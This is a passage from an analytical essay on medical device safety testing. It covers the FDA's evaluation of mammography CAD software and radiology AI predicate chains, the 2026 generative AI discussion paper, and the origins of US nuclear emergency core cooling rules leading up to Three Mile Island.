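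The claims that companies based on this kind of test changed over time. R2 had approval to say that ImageChecker could lead to early detection of 30,500 additional cancers for every 100,000 that screening found. According to beudamed's *Analyzer, Medical Image*, the FDA replaced this in February 2002 with "up to 23.4%" of cancers, and only among women with a mammogram 9 to 24 months earlier. For another version, which R2 had tested on data from the original trials, Diagnostic Imaging reported an estimate of 14,200 instead of 30,500. The software versions differed, but so did the assumptions about which missed cancers to count. R2 later won approval to claim a "clinically significant reduction in missed cancers", as quoted in AuntMinnie's *R2 beefs up software, workflow capabilities*. The approval summary for Second Look had already used that phrase, so R2 was now borrowing wording from a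 product that came after its own.

The software was not popular at first. ImageChecker cost $179,500, and Edward Sickles, a leading breast radiologist, told Diagnostic Imaging that it was "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist". Two years after approval, CancerNetwork found only a handful of centres offering it on site. In 2002 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, increased its payment for computer-aided readings, so clinics could earn money from each use whether or not the software found anything. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography with and without Computer-aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that the technology spread rapidly after this, despite sparse evidence that it improved accuracy. US clinics were using it for 25 to 30 percent of mammograms by 2008, according to ecancer's *Study shows that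 computer-aided detection has a role to play*, and for most of them by 2015.

### What happened in ordinary clinics

In 2007 a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities started using ImageChecker during that time, so the team could compare those facilities' results before and after.

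| At the seven facilities | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Women with cancer recalled (sensitivity) | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 2.98 | 2.63 |

The increases in recalls and biopsies were statistically significant, but the changes in sensitivity and cancers found were not. Much of any gain in detection seemed to be in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that are confined to the milk ducts and often never become dangerous. Fenton's team estimated that about 157 women would be recalled, and 15 would have a biopsy, for each additional cancer found. Nationwide use could add about $550 million a year to screening costs.

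The study gave stronger evidence about false alarms than about missed cancers, because only 156 women with cancer had their mammograms read with the software. The margin of error around the 84.0 percent ran from 77.3 to 89.4 percent. The FDA's 88 percent falls inside that range, so the data did not disprove it.

Lehman and colleagues had far more data. Radiology Monthly's *Computer-Aided Detection did not improve Digital Screening Mammography's Diagnostic Accuracy* (2015) reports that they compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with detection software and 129,807 read without it, from 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009. The mammograms were read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities, and 3,159 of the women had a diagnosis of breast cancer within a year of screening. Sensitivity was 85.3 percent with the software and 87.3 percent without. No other measure of screening performance improved,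 although The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography* notes that the software was again associated with finding more ductal carcinoma in situ. The study was not randomised, so clinics that bought the software may have differed from those that did not. Even so, it included enough cancers that it would very likely have detected an eight-point gain.

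False marks probably explain much of why software that marks most missed cancers failed to help. MammoReader made about three on each cancer-free mammogram, and Fenton's team estimated that there were nearly 2,000 false marks in screening for every mark on a real cancer. Radiologists soon learn to dismiss marks, including a few that are correct.

The other possibility is the complacency that Krieger had described in 1996. Patient Care reported on an experiment in which radiologists caught about 83 percent of the cancers that the software marked, whether or not they could see its marks. For cancers it failed to mark, their detection rate dropped from 37.4 percent without the software to 30.1 percent with it. Under the instructions for these products, radiologists must not treat an unmarked area as safe, but people do not always follow such instructions. Neither half of the 1998 test counted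 cancers that radiologists missed while using the software, so the test could not have revealed this effect.

### Why a British trial found the opposite

Some studies favoured the software. In AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* (2008), Matthew Gromet reported better detection at a large US practice. The most important study was CADET II, a British trial published as *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), which enrolled 31,057 women at three English centres. In the main comparison, 28,723 of them had their films read both by two people, the usual practice in Britain, and by one person using a newer version of ImageChecker. The two readers found 199 of 227 cancers, with a recall rate of 3.4 percent. The single reader with software found 198, with a recall rate of 3.9 percent.

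This result does not contradict Fenton's or Lehman's, because CADET II compared the software with a second human reader, whereas the US studies compared it with no assistance. The trial had no group in which one person read the films without help, so it did not measure how much the software added. Some of the single readers might have done nearly as well alone.

The readers were also working in a trial, with software several years newer than the version in Fenton's study, and they recalled far fewer women than American radiologists did. AuntMinnie (2008) reports that the researchers lacked full data on cancers diagnosed after a clear mammogram, which makes both detection rates look better than they were. Even so, CADET II is good evidence for a narrower use of the software, replacing the second reader where there would otherwise be two. American clinics usually had only one reader and used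 the software in addition to that reader.

### The correction

The FDA issued guidance on clinical testing on 3 July 2012, more than sixteen years after the workshop that was meant to start the work. The current version is the FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022). The guidance is not binding, but it made the reader study the expected form of evidence. In a typical study, a group of radiologists reads the same images with and without the software and scores how suspicious each case looks. Some cases contain confirmed cancers. Researchers then plot the share of cancers caught against the share of cancer-free cases wrongly flagged at every cut-off, and measure the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a reader gives a random case with cancer a higher score than a random case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

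The AUC combines the two halves of the old test into one measure. A radiologist who recalls more women will catch more cancers, but the AUC rises only if the radiologist also gets better at telling women with cancer from women without it. In the 2007 study, Fenton's team estimated an AUC of 0.871 for readings with ImageChecker and 0.919 without it.

A reader study also needs few cases and readers. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* used 120 cases and 19 radiologists to show that the software raised the share of cancers identified from 32 to 42 percent and the recall rate from 17 to 24 percent.

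In February 2020, the FDA moved this software from class III to class II, which let new products use the 510(k) route, subject to the special controls in 21 CFR 892.2070. The regulation, as reproduced in Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*, requires results showing that the device "improves reader performance in the intended use population". Class II therefore explicitly requires evidence that the software was approved without under class III, the strictest class, so the strictness of a legal route is a poor guide to whether its test measures the right thing.

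Several parts of the first evaluation remain in use. The regulation still defines these products by their ability to mark or highlight parts of an image for a clinician, much as ImageChecker's approval did. Companies still measure how well the software performs alone and rely heavily on stored images with known outcomes. The regulation also allows standalone tests or side-by-side comparisons instead of a reader study "as applicable", which leaves room for argument about when a reader study is necessary.

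What counts as an improvement has also become less clear. For a later breast-imaging product, described in Innolitics' *PowerLook Tomo Detection Software*, the maker had to show that radiologists using it read faster and were no less accurate. The AUC went from 0.841 to 0.850, and reading time fell by 29 percent. Faster reading helps a busy clinic, but the benefit promised in 1998 was finding more cancers. MammoScreen 4, cleared in 2025, met the more demanding test. Its Innolitics record describes three reader studies in which radiologists were more accurate with the software than without it.

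A large study exposed the blind spot nine years after the approval, the FDA's guidance addressed it after fourteen years, and a regulation did so after almost twenty-two. Liebowitz and Margolis would probably accept this as a failure. People had described a better test before the approval, it was cheap by the standards of the industry, and the FDA could have required it of every company at once. Companies with approved products had little reason to volunteer for the test, and after 2002 clinics had a financial reason not to ask for it.

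The change came in response to studies rather than an accident. Both Fenton's and Lehman's teams drew the decisive evidence from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network that links mammogram records to cancer registries. A single clinic could not have noticed the problem because it sees too few cancers to tell whether the product is useful.

### Counting the cancers that screening misses

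A reader study still takes place outside normal work, with an unusually high number of cancers and radiologists who know they are taking part. The Swedish MASAI trial tested a modern AI system in routine screening instead. Between 2021 and 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

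The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. It reflects how radiologists' use of the software affects patients, including any cancers radiologists miss because they trust it too much. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI. This met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported screening was no worse, though the difference in favour of AI could be due to chance. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without, with the same specificity, and radiologists had 44 percent fewer readings with AI.

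MASAI's result applies to one AI system in a country where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. It is based on 175 interval cancers among those 106,000 women, and the researchers had to wait two years after screening to count them. A company that updates its software every year could not run a trial like this for each version.

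## Radiology AI since 2018: chains of clearances and a new test for generative AI

To sell new radiology software in the US, most companies need to show only that it is substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. The law does not require a trial like MASAI for each one. The maker of the earlier product may have shown the same about a still earlier one, and so on back to a device that had no predecessor when the FDA reviewed it. Viz.ai made that first device for software that alerts doctors to urgent scans.

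In a large vessel occlusion, a clot blocks one of the main arteries supplying the brain, and the damage grows until doctors restore blood flow. Viz.ai's software, then called ContaCT, analyses CT scans for these blockages. When it detects a possible blockage, it alerts a stroke specialist directly while a radiologist reads the scan as usual. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route on 13 February 2018, two months before IDx-DR.

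Imaging Technology News (2018) reported a sensitivity and specificity of 90 percent and a median of under six minutes from scan to alert. In over 95 percent of cases, the alert reached the specialist sooner than the usual process did, by 52 minutes on average. That is a large gain for a condition in which delay does harm, but these times measure how soon a specialist hears about a patient, not how well the patient recovers.

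The FDA built the new class, 21 CFR 892.2080, around this design. According to the regulation's text on Innolitics, the software may notify clinicians about a scan, but it does not mark a location in the image or remove cases from the reading queue. Usual care "remains the default option for all cases". The special controls, reproduced in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, require companies to report the two things Viz.ai had measured: diagnostic accuracy and "triage effectiveness" (for example, a shorter time to review).

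Much of the safety case depends on usual care continuing unchanged. If the software misses a blockage, the patient should be no worse off than without it, because a radiologist still reads every scan. But this holds only if nobody takes the absence of an alert as evidence that there is no blockage. ImageChecker's instructions depended on a similar assumption about unmarked areas, and measuring how quickly correct alerts arrive cannot test that assumption. In *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, the FDA later warned hospitals that users of this kind of stroke software may not fully understand what it is for, and that companies may not have designed and tested it for every artery in the brain.

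### How the class grew

Later companies could use the 510(k) route, as the FDA pointed out when it announced the decision. Four examples show some of what the class later included.

| Device | Date | Condition | Part of the body | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContaCT (Viz.ai) | February 2018 | Blocked large artery | Brain | Alert |
| CuraRad-ICH (CuraCloud) | April 2020 | Bleeding inside the skull | Brain | Alert |
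| Viz LVO (Viz.ai) | October 2022 | Blocked large artery | Brain | Alert |
| Viz AAA (Viz.ai) | February 2023 | Bulge in the body's main artery | Abdomen | Alert |

CuraRad-ICH, which the FDA cleared in a 2020 letter, came from a new company and addressed a new condition. Viz LVO is ContaCT renamed, according to its summary on Innolitics, so the task and organ stayed the same. Viz AAA, which the FDA cleared under the same regulation, examines the abdomen instead of the brain. All these devices produce the same kind of output because the regulation allows no other.

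These four devices share a class but may not form a single chain of predicates, because each company chooses its own predicate from the suitable devices on sale. ContaCT was the first device in the class, so any chain that stays within the class leads back to it. The retinal chain from IDx-DR to iPredict-DR is simpler, because the disease, organ and output stayed the same at every step.

Time to review is still worth knowing, but it suits the first device in the class better than some of the later ones. In a stroke, saving 52 minutes can determine how much of the brain survives. An abdominal aortic aneurysm that has not burst usually needs monitoring or planned surgery, so whether anyone follows it up matters more than whether a doctor hears about it in six minutes or sixty.

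### What studies of the chains found

Almost all medical AI in the United States reaches the market through 510(k). The cardiologist George Siontis and colleagues reviewed the 903 devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024, in a study described by Hayes (2025) in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*. The FDA had cleared 877 of them, or 97 percent, through 510(k) and authorised only 22 through De Novo. The American Hospital Association gives a similar share, more than 96 percent, according to the trade magazine 24x7. The total had grown to over 1,300 devices by December 2025, according to AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association.

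Muehlematter and colleagues (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, traced the predicates of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate with no AI. In some radiology and haematology chains, the last predicate with an AI component dated from 2001. The AI's task also changed often along the radiology chains, which the researchers considered a safety concern.

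The pattern had changed little by 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) covers all 168 AI devices authorised that year, three-quarters of them in radiology. The researchers identified 141 different predicates, 50 of them without AI. Only 4 of the 141 had come through De Novo, and the other 137 through 510(k). A typical new device is therefore at least two comparisons away from a device the FDA reviewed as the first of its kind.

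The predicates were also young, with a median age of 2.2 years. This is partly reassuring, because companies mostly compare their products with recent technology. But at that rate a chain could grow to four or five links within a decade, and few companies return to the original device. Only 14 of the 141 predicates served more than one of the devices cleared in 2024.

A chain can lose accuracy even if the task never changes. Suppose reviewers accept a new device if its sensitivity is no more than 2 points below its predicate's. The first device has a sensitivity of 90 percent. Its successor passes with 88, the next with 86, and the fifth successor with 80. Every comparison is acceptable, but reviewers would reject the last device if they compared it with the first. The FDA has no general 2-point allowance, and nobody has shown that radiology AI is declining in this way. The example shows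 why a chain of relative tests needs a fixed minimum, but the retinal regulation, for one, contains no such number.

Changes of task between a device and its predicate are easier to document. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024) mapped the predicates of 98 radiology products for detection, diagnosis or triage, 67 of which were for triage. They found "significant deviations in clinical function" between devices and the predicates their makers had claimed. For more than half of the products, the public records did not explain how the company had decided which test cases truly had the disease. Only 13 appeared in peer-reviewed publications, and only two had been through a prospective study.

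Siontis's team found similar gaps. Of the 903 devices, 505 had a clinical performance study when the FDA cleared them. For almost a quarter, the company stated it had done none, and for nearly a fifth there was no record either way. The first devices in both the retinal and stroke classes had clinical studies, so a successor can reach the market with less clinical evidence than the first device in its class needed. However, some of the devices without a study may not need one, because a product that removes noise from an image raises fewer clinical questions than one that looks for strokes.

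All these studies rely mainly on public documents, so they may miss evidence that a company gave the FDA but left out of its public summary. They also do not show how many patients were harmed. Siontis's team counted 43 recalls among the 903 devices, on average 1.2 years after authorisation, but a recall can concern a cable or a software installer. Muehlematter and colleagues concluded that only a few recalls might have affected the AI parts.

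This supports the present system, but only weakly. Software that misses a tumour leaves a scan that looks normal, so a hospital is less likely to notice the failure than it would be to notice a broken scanner. No recall would have revealed that ImageChecker was not helping radiologists find more cancers. There is good evidence that what the devices do has drifted, but it is still unknown whether the drift has hurt patients.

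### Should one clearance count for the next product?

Some companies thought the chain of clearances was too burdensome. On 21 October 2025 Rubrum Advising petitioned the FDA on behalf of Harrison.ai, a maker of radiology AI. Under the proposal, as Carey describes it in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, a company with one cleared triage product could sell later triage products without a new 510(k). A company with one clearance for detection software, diagnosis software or software that combines the two could do the same in all three of those categories. The special controls and quality rules would still apply, and the company would have to monitor its products after sale, train users and disclose performance information.

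The petition argued that the existing process keeps useful software from American patients. In the United States, companies often sell a version limited to a few narrowly defined findings, while hospitals in Europe get the full product. The hospital association also complains that 510(k) limits how many uses a company can apply for at once. This limit matters more for modern software that can check a single scan for dozens of conditions. The petition also argued that the special controls for detection and diagnosis were already "largely aligned", and that the FDA had used its power to grant partial exemptions in 2018.

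The Radiological Society of North America opposed the exemption in its comments (RSNA, 2026). It accepted that the petition described real problems but argued that success with one product is weak evidence of success with the next. A company whose product finds cancer on mammograms faces different patients, physics and kinds of error when it turns to lung nodules. Even a model that works well in one hospital may do worse in another. RSNA also pointed out that monitoring after sale remains underdeveloped, so removing the review would leave almost no independent check.

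The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that most of the more than 45 public comments had also opposed it. The agency gave four main reasons.

- A clearance shows that one device met the standard. It does not show that the company is good at developing such devices, or that it will use the same methods again.
- Detection and diagnosis need different tests. Software that searches a whole image for suspicious areas has a different job from software that scores an area the doctor has already chosen.
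- Radiologists cannot reliably catch the software's mistakes by looking at the images. After a suspicious mammogram, a doctor may need a biopsy to learn whether the software was right.
- The petition would let each company judge its own risks and design its own monitoring plan, but gave the FDA no way to evaluate those plans.

The agency supported the first reason with its own records. Over several years, it had put every application under one product code for this kind of software on hold, each time partly because of problems with the company's performance tests or results. Many of these companies already had an authorised product of the same general type. This is the strongest evidence in the dispute because it bears directly on whether experience with one device predicts good testing of the next. It also counts against the idea that reviewers clear any device with little scrutiny if it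 resembles a predicate.

The second reason is harder to reconcile with the FDA's own practice. If tests for one task do not carry over to another, the agency should worry about the mismatches between devices and predicates that Youssef and colleagues found. The two cases differ in that a 510(k) applicant must submit evidence about the new device, whatever its predicate did. But the FDA still uses that evidence to judge whether the device matches an older one.

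As an alternative, the FDA recommended predetermined change control plans, in which a company describes future changes to its software and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes later without applying again. This suits a company that expects to retrain its stroke software on new data every year, but it is much less useful for adding thirty new diseases, which is closer to what Harrison.ai was asking for.

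Only 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 had one of these plans. RSNA wants the FDA to make them mandatory and to give both radiologists and manufacturers a way to report problems to the agency. Its reasoning differs from Harrison.ai's. RSNA argues that current rules often keep a model "locked" after clearance, so it can become less accurate as patients and scanners change. A template can thus do harm by preventing companies from improving products that have already passed.

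### A test modelled on medical training

The petition concerned software that does one defined job. Generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content, is harder to fit into the chain because one product may answer almost any medical question. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how to evaluate such devices. The paper states that it is not guidance and changes no policy, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

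According to the discussion paper quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), methods developed for "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not be appropriate for generative AI. IDx-DR receives four photographs and gives one of two results, so researchers can learn a good deal about it from a trial of 900 people. A medical chatbot may receive any question in any wording and can answer in countless ways. Even if patients' cases differed only in 20 yes-or-no features, there would be more than a million combinations.

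Rare, dangerous answers are a bigger problem for testers than the number of combinations. A random sample can estimate how often a chatbot is wrong on average, however many questions are possible. But if testers see no dangerous answer in *n* randomly chosen conversations, they can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 at that confidence level, they need about 30,000 conversations with no dangerous answers, and someone qualified has to judge each one. They also need to know what real patients will ask, which is hard before anyone has used the product.

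The FDA's first proposal is to sort devices by risk along two axes. One axis measures what the software does. Software for high blood pressure might only explain a reading (non-directive), tell the patient to take a higher dose (action-directing), change the dose with a clinician supervising, or change it alone. The other axis measures how bad the consequences of relying on a wrong answer would be, from limited to severe. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that this resembles ISO 14971, the existing standard for managing device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. A mistake is more likely to reach the patient when there is less supervision.

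The second proposal borrows from the way medicine trains and licenses doctors. A doctor passes examinations, practises under supervision and undergoes periodic checks. For software, the FDA describes two stages:

1. Benchmarking tests the product's clinical knowledge, analysis and safety behaviour on reusable sets of questions or cases.
2. Clinical confirmation then checks it in more realistic conditions. The company might run it on past patients' data, have it work silently alongside doctors ("shadow deployment"), test it on people acting as patients, or run a prospective study.

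The FDA would test the finished product that patients or doctors use, rather than only the general-purpose model underneath. This is sensible, since a company can greatly change a model's behaviour through the instructions and information it supplies. Model makers could voluntarily send the agency a file about their models. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing it would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device company would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective.

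The comparison with doctors has limits. Passing a medical examination is useful evidence about a person partly because people who can pass it usually have many other abilities, such as noticing when a patient is confused. Software may pass without having those abilities. Clinical confirmation, the second stage, could catch some of these failures, so it probably matters more than the first. Reusable benchmarks also have the problem Branford and Kraft described, in which developers learn to do well on the test itself.

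According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, the agency suggests two possible standards for comparison, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician in practice. If the panel is good, it is the stricter test, and a product could beat the median clinician and still fall well short of it. The median might be fairer where patients would otherwise see an ordinary doctor, though patients who would otherwise see nobody might benefit from a product that meets neither standard.

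The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Companies might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have clinicians review a sample of outputs and watch for declining performance. This would address a gap in the older tests, which measure a product only once. However, monitoring only protects patients if the FDA can act on bad results, and Lenz points out that the proposals may require new legal authority. Lenz adds that the agency has suggested this trade for other devices before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

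### More than 500 comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI: Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*. The main camps had formed well before that. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, January 2025) reported that AdvaMed considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways. An earlier request for advice on monitoring AI devices had also split respondents, according to MedTech Dive. Patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies wanted no new requirements.

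The same dispute over responsibility returned in October 2026, when hospital and doctors' groups asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They argued that the makers are best placed to evaluate their own products. The makers do have better access to the software, but a hospital often knows more about its patients and how its staff use a tool.

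The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the idea of two axes but objects to using them as an unofficial classification system. It warns that if a small difference in description brings a much heavier burden, companies will design their products around the boundary instead of the risk. The concern is reasonable, because the FDA's scheme could give companies a strong incentive to phrase advice as information. The discussion paper acknowledges that adding "talk to your doctor" does not stop a statement from being an instruction.

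The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency", which it thinks suggests a general, human-like ability. It would prefer companies to show that a product can perform particular tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. This is more precise and would make failures easier to find, but somebody has to list the tasks in advance, and like any first list of risks, that list could miss problems nobody had thought of. Testing open-ended conversations as well would give evaluators a chance to find them.

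### The pilot and the next template

While the FDA collects advice, a few generative AI products are already on their way to patients. Under its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the FDA can choose not to enforce some requirements, including authorisation before sale, for digital devices used in a new Medicare payment programme for chronic conditions. The devices must support clinician-supervised care and must not pose a potential for serious risk. The FDA expects to choose about ten US manufacturers in each of four areas of care.

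Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* lists the four companies that had joined by 21 August 2026. Two of them, Cadence Solutions and Limbic, use generative AI. Cadence helps clinicians adjust blood pressure medicine, and Limbic's voice agent delivers cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment, to people with depression or anxiety. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* describes the sessions as 20-minute phone calls with clinician oversight.

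Participants must collect data on how their products perform in use, and the FDA expects them to apply for normal authorisation later. It also asks prospective participants for goals and a statistical plan based on patient outcomes. The pilot is more ambitious in this respect than the stroke alert's first evaluation, because a company would have to examine whether patients get better as well as whether the software does its part quickly. The results will be harder to interpret without a comparable group that doesn't use the software, since many people with depression improve over time anyway.

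The pilot may influence the eventual rules more than the discussion paper does. Its participants and the FDA have to agree now on what to measure, how often to report and what counts as success. When these companies apply for authorisation, their data will be among the first evidence the agency has about generative AI in care. But the pilot excludes devices that could pose serious risks, so methods that work in the pilot may miss the failures that matter most in settings such as emergency departments.

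The discussion paper departs from part of the old template by treating performance as something to check repeatedly and the way people use a product as a factor in its safety. But Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for two steps device makers already follow: checking that a product meets its specification and checking that it meets users' needs. The legal process has not changed either, so the first De Novo authorisation of a generative AI device would still set the special controls for its successors.

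CDRH, the FDA's device centre, also hopes to influence regulators abroad. Its director, Michelle Tarver, said in the FDA's announcement that the approach could serve as "a potential model for regulators around the world". Other countries might then copy the FDA's choice between a panel and a median clinician before anyone knows which works better. The FDA could keep that choice open at modest cost by asking the first applicants to report both comparisons on the same cases and to save those cases for testing later products.

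## Nuclear reactor cooling rules: one accident chosen as the standard case

US regulators published the rules for emergency cooling in nuclear reactors in 1974, 24 years before the FDA approved ImageChecker. They are still in force, so there is half a century of evidence on what happens when reviewers build a safety test around one accident.

The cooling rules were written for light-water reactors, the type that US power companies run. The uranium fuel in these reactors sits inside thin metal tubes, called cladding. Ordinary water flows past the tubes and carries away heat to make steam. Shutting the reactor down stops the chain reaction, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, which can melt if it is left without water.

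### Why regulators chose the largest pipe

A design-basis accident is an event that a company must show its reactor can survive. Regulators pick a severe one, reasoning that a plant that can survive it should also survive milder accidents. For research reactors, the obvious choice was a sudden surge of power. Commercial reactors had controls that limited how fast power could rise, so regulators focused instead on the loss of cooling water, according to *The Commercial Demand is Born*, an online history of early reactor licensing. A *Book Review* of the nuclear history *Safe Enough?* says that, for the worst case, officials imagined the largest pipe in the cooling system suddenly breaking in half.

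According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) short history of nuclear regulation, experts at first counted on the containment building, the heavy structure around the reactor, to hold in a small plant even if the core melted. But reactors grew quickly in the 1960s, and manufacturers did not enlarge the containment buildings in proportion. In October 1967 a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported that a melted core could break through containment if emergency cooling failed. From then on, the NRC explains, public safety depended heavily on emergency cooling systems, with which engineers had very little experience.

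The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both regulated and promoted nuclear power, had planned a test reactor in Idaho to study the loss of coolant, but it diverted money from the project to a different type of reactor. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated model core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure held back the emergency water, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed too much from a real plant to prove that emergency cooling would fail, but nobody had predicted the result, so it cast doubt on the calculations behind every licence.

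### From interim criteria to a permanent rule

The AEC tried to settle the matter quickly and quietly. It withheld the results even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It decided to publish interim criteria before its task force had finished studying the problem, and announced them in June 1971. The criteria in effect limited the heat a reactor could produce, which would force some plants to run at lower power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, called them "operationally vague and meaningless", and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of its doubts. The AEC decided to hold public hearings, partly to keep the dispute from delaying the licensing of individual plants.

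The hearings ran from January 1972 to July 1973, and the AEC published the permanent rule, 10 CFR 50.46, in January 1974. The reactor maker Westinghouse compared the rule with the interim criteria and listed the new treatment of break sizes and decay heat among the added safety margins. Public criticism had therefore made the first test stricter in less than three years.

The rule sets five requirements, which the eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* gives in full.

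| Calculated result of the accident | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | No more than 2,200 °F (1,204 °C) |
| Cladding turned to oxide at any point | No more than 17% of its thickness |
| Hydrogen from cladding reacting with water or steam | No more than 1% of what all the cladding around the fuel could produce |
| Shape of the core | Water can still cool it |
| Long-term cooling | Keeps the core at an acceptably low temperature for as long as decay heat requires |

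The first two limits exist because very hot cladding reacts with steam and becomes brittle. It can then shatter, and the fuel may collapse into a heap that water cannot cool. According to a later NRC paper, the AEC concluded that cladding that could still bend was the best guarantee of an intact core.

Nobody can snap the main pipe of a working power plant to see what happens, so every result comes from a calculation and depends on its assumptions. The AEC therefore prescribed the calculation as well as the limits. The eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50* contains the method, which in simplified form goes like this:

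1. Assume that the reactor has been running at 2 percent above its licensed power.
2. Take the heat from decaying fission products to be 1.2 times the values in a draft industry standard of October 1971.
3. Break pipes of various sizes, up to the largest, and calculate the escaping flow with a formula published in 1965.
4. Assume the most damaging single failure in the emergency cooling equipment.
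5. For some breaks, count as lost all the emergency water injected while escaping steam is carrying it past the core, much as happened in Idaho.
6. Calculate how fast the cladding reacts with steam from a 1962 equation, and assume that the steam never runs out.
7. Compare the results with the limits.

The first two steps alone raise this decay heat 22 percent above the standard's value at licensed power (1.02 × 1.2 = 1.224). Engineers call such deliberate pessimism conservatism. It allowed the AEC to license plants without knowing exactly how a real accident would unfold. But a calculation that errs on purpose at so many steps is a poor guide to what operators would see on their instruments.

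According to another NRC paper, Appendix K has about 40 required or acceptable features and was at first the only method the rule allowed. The template now had the force of law, and manufacturers had invested in it. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), an expert panel that reviews licence applications, reported to the AEC that all four US makers of light-water reactors had built computer models to fit Appendix K.

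### What received less attention

Appendix K covered small leaks because it required calculations for a range of break sizes. The range was meant to find the most severe calculated case. The calculations allowed for an equipment failure in one part of the emergency system, but not for someone turning the system off.

That omission matters more for a small leak than for a large one. Only automatic equipment can respond fast enough to a large break, but a small leak develops slowly enough for operators to help or make things worse. This was a central argument of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), which President Carter set up after the accident at that Pennsylvania plant. It is usually called the Kemeny Commission, after its chairman, John Kemeny.

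Regulators had thought that leaving operators out made an analysis more conservative. Roger Mattson, a senior NRC official, told the commission that people had seen the operator as "a force for good". Leaving operators out is conservative only if they never do harm.

The rules also missed combinations of minor faults, because applicants had to analyse what would happen if one component failed, but not if two failed independently. The NRC, which took over regulation from the AEC in 1975, also concentrated its design reviews on equipment labelled "safety-related". At Three Mile Island, a relief valve could open to lower the pressure in the cooling system, and a block valve behind it could stop the flow if the relief valve stuck open. The Kemeny Commission found that neither valve had the label, because the presence of each was treated as a reason not to label the other.

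### Warnings before the accident

The AEC had itself commissioned a study that could have corrected the emphasis. The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) appeared as a draft in 1974 and in final form in 1975. It estimated the likelihood and consequences of many different sequences of equipment failures and human errors, instead of starting from one standard accident.

The Reactor Safety Study found that small leaks were much more likely than the large break and could have the same consequences. By 1979, US reactors had run for a combined total of more than 400 years. The Kemeny Commission concluded from the study's figures that an accident like Three Mile Island "should have been expected" in that time. Yet the NRC had not used the study systematically in its design reviews.

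In September 1977 something very similar happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from Babcock & Wilcox, the company that also supplied Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open at the top of the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water. The pressure fell as water escaped, but the water level in the pressuriser rose. The operators apparently relied on the rising level and interfered with the emergency pumps. The incident had no serious consequences, because the reactor was running at only 9 percent power and somebody closed the block valve after about 20 minutes.

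Several people saw how dangerous this could have been:

- A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel, and urged the company to give operators clear instructions.
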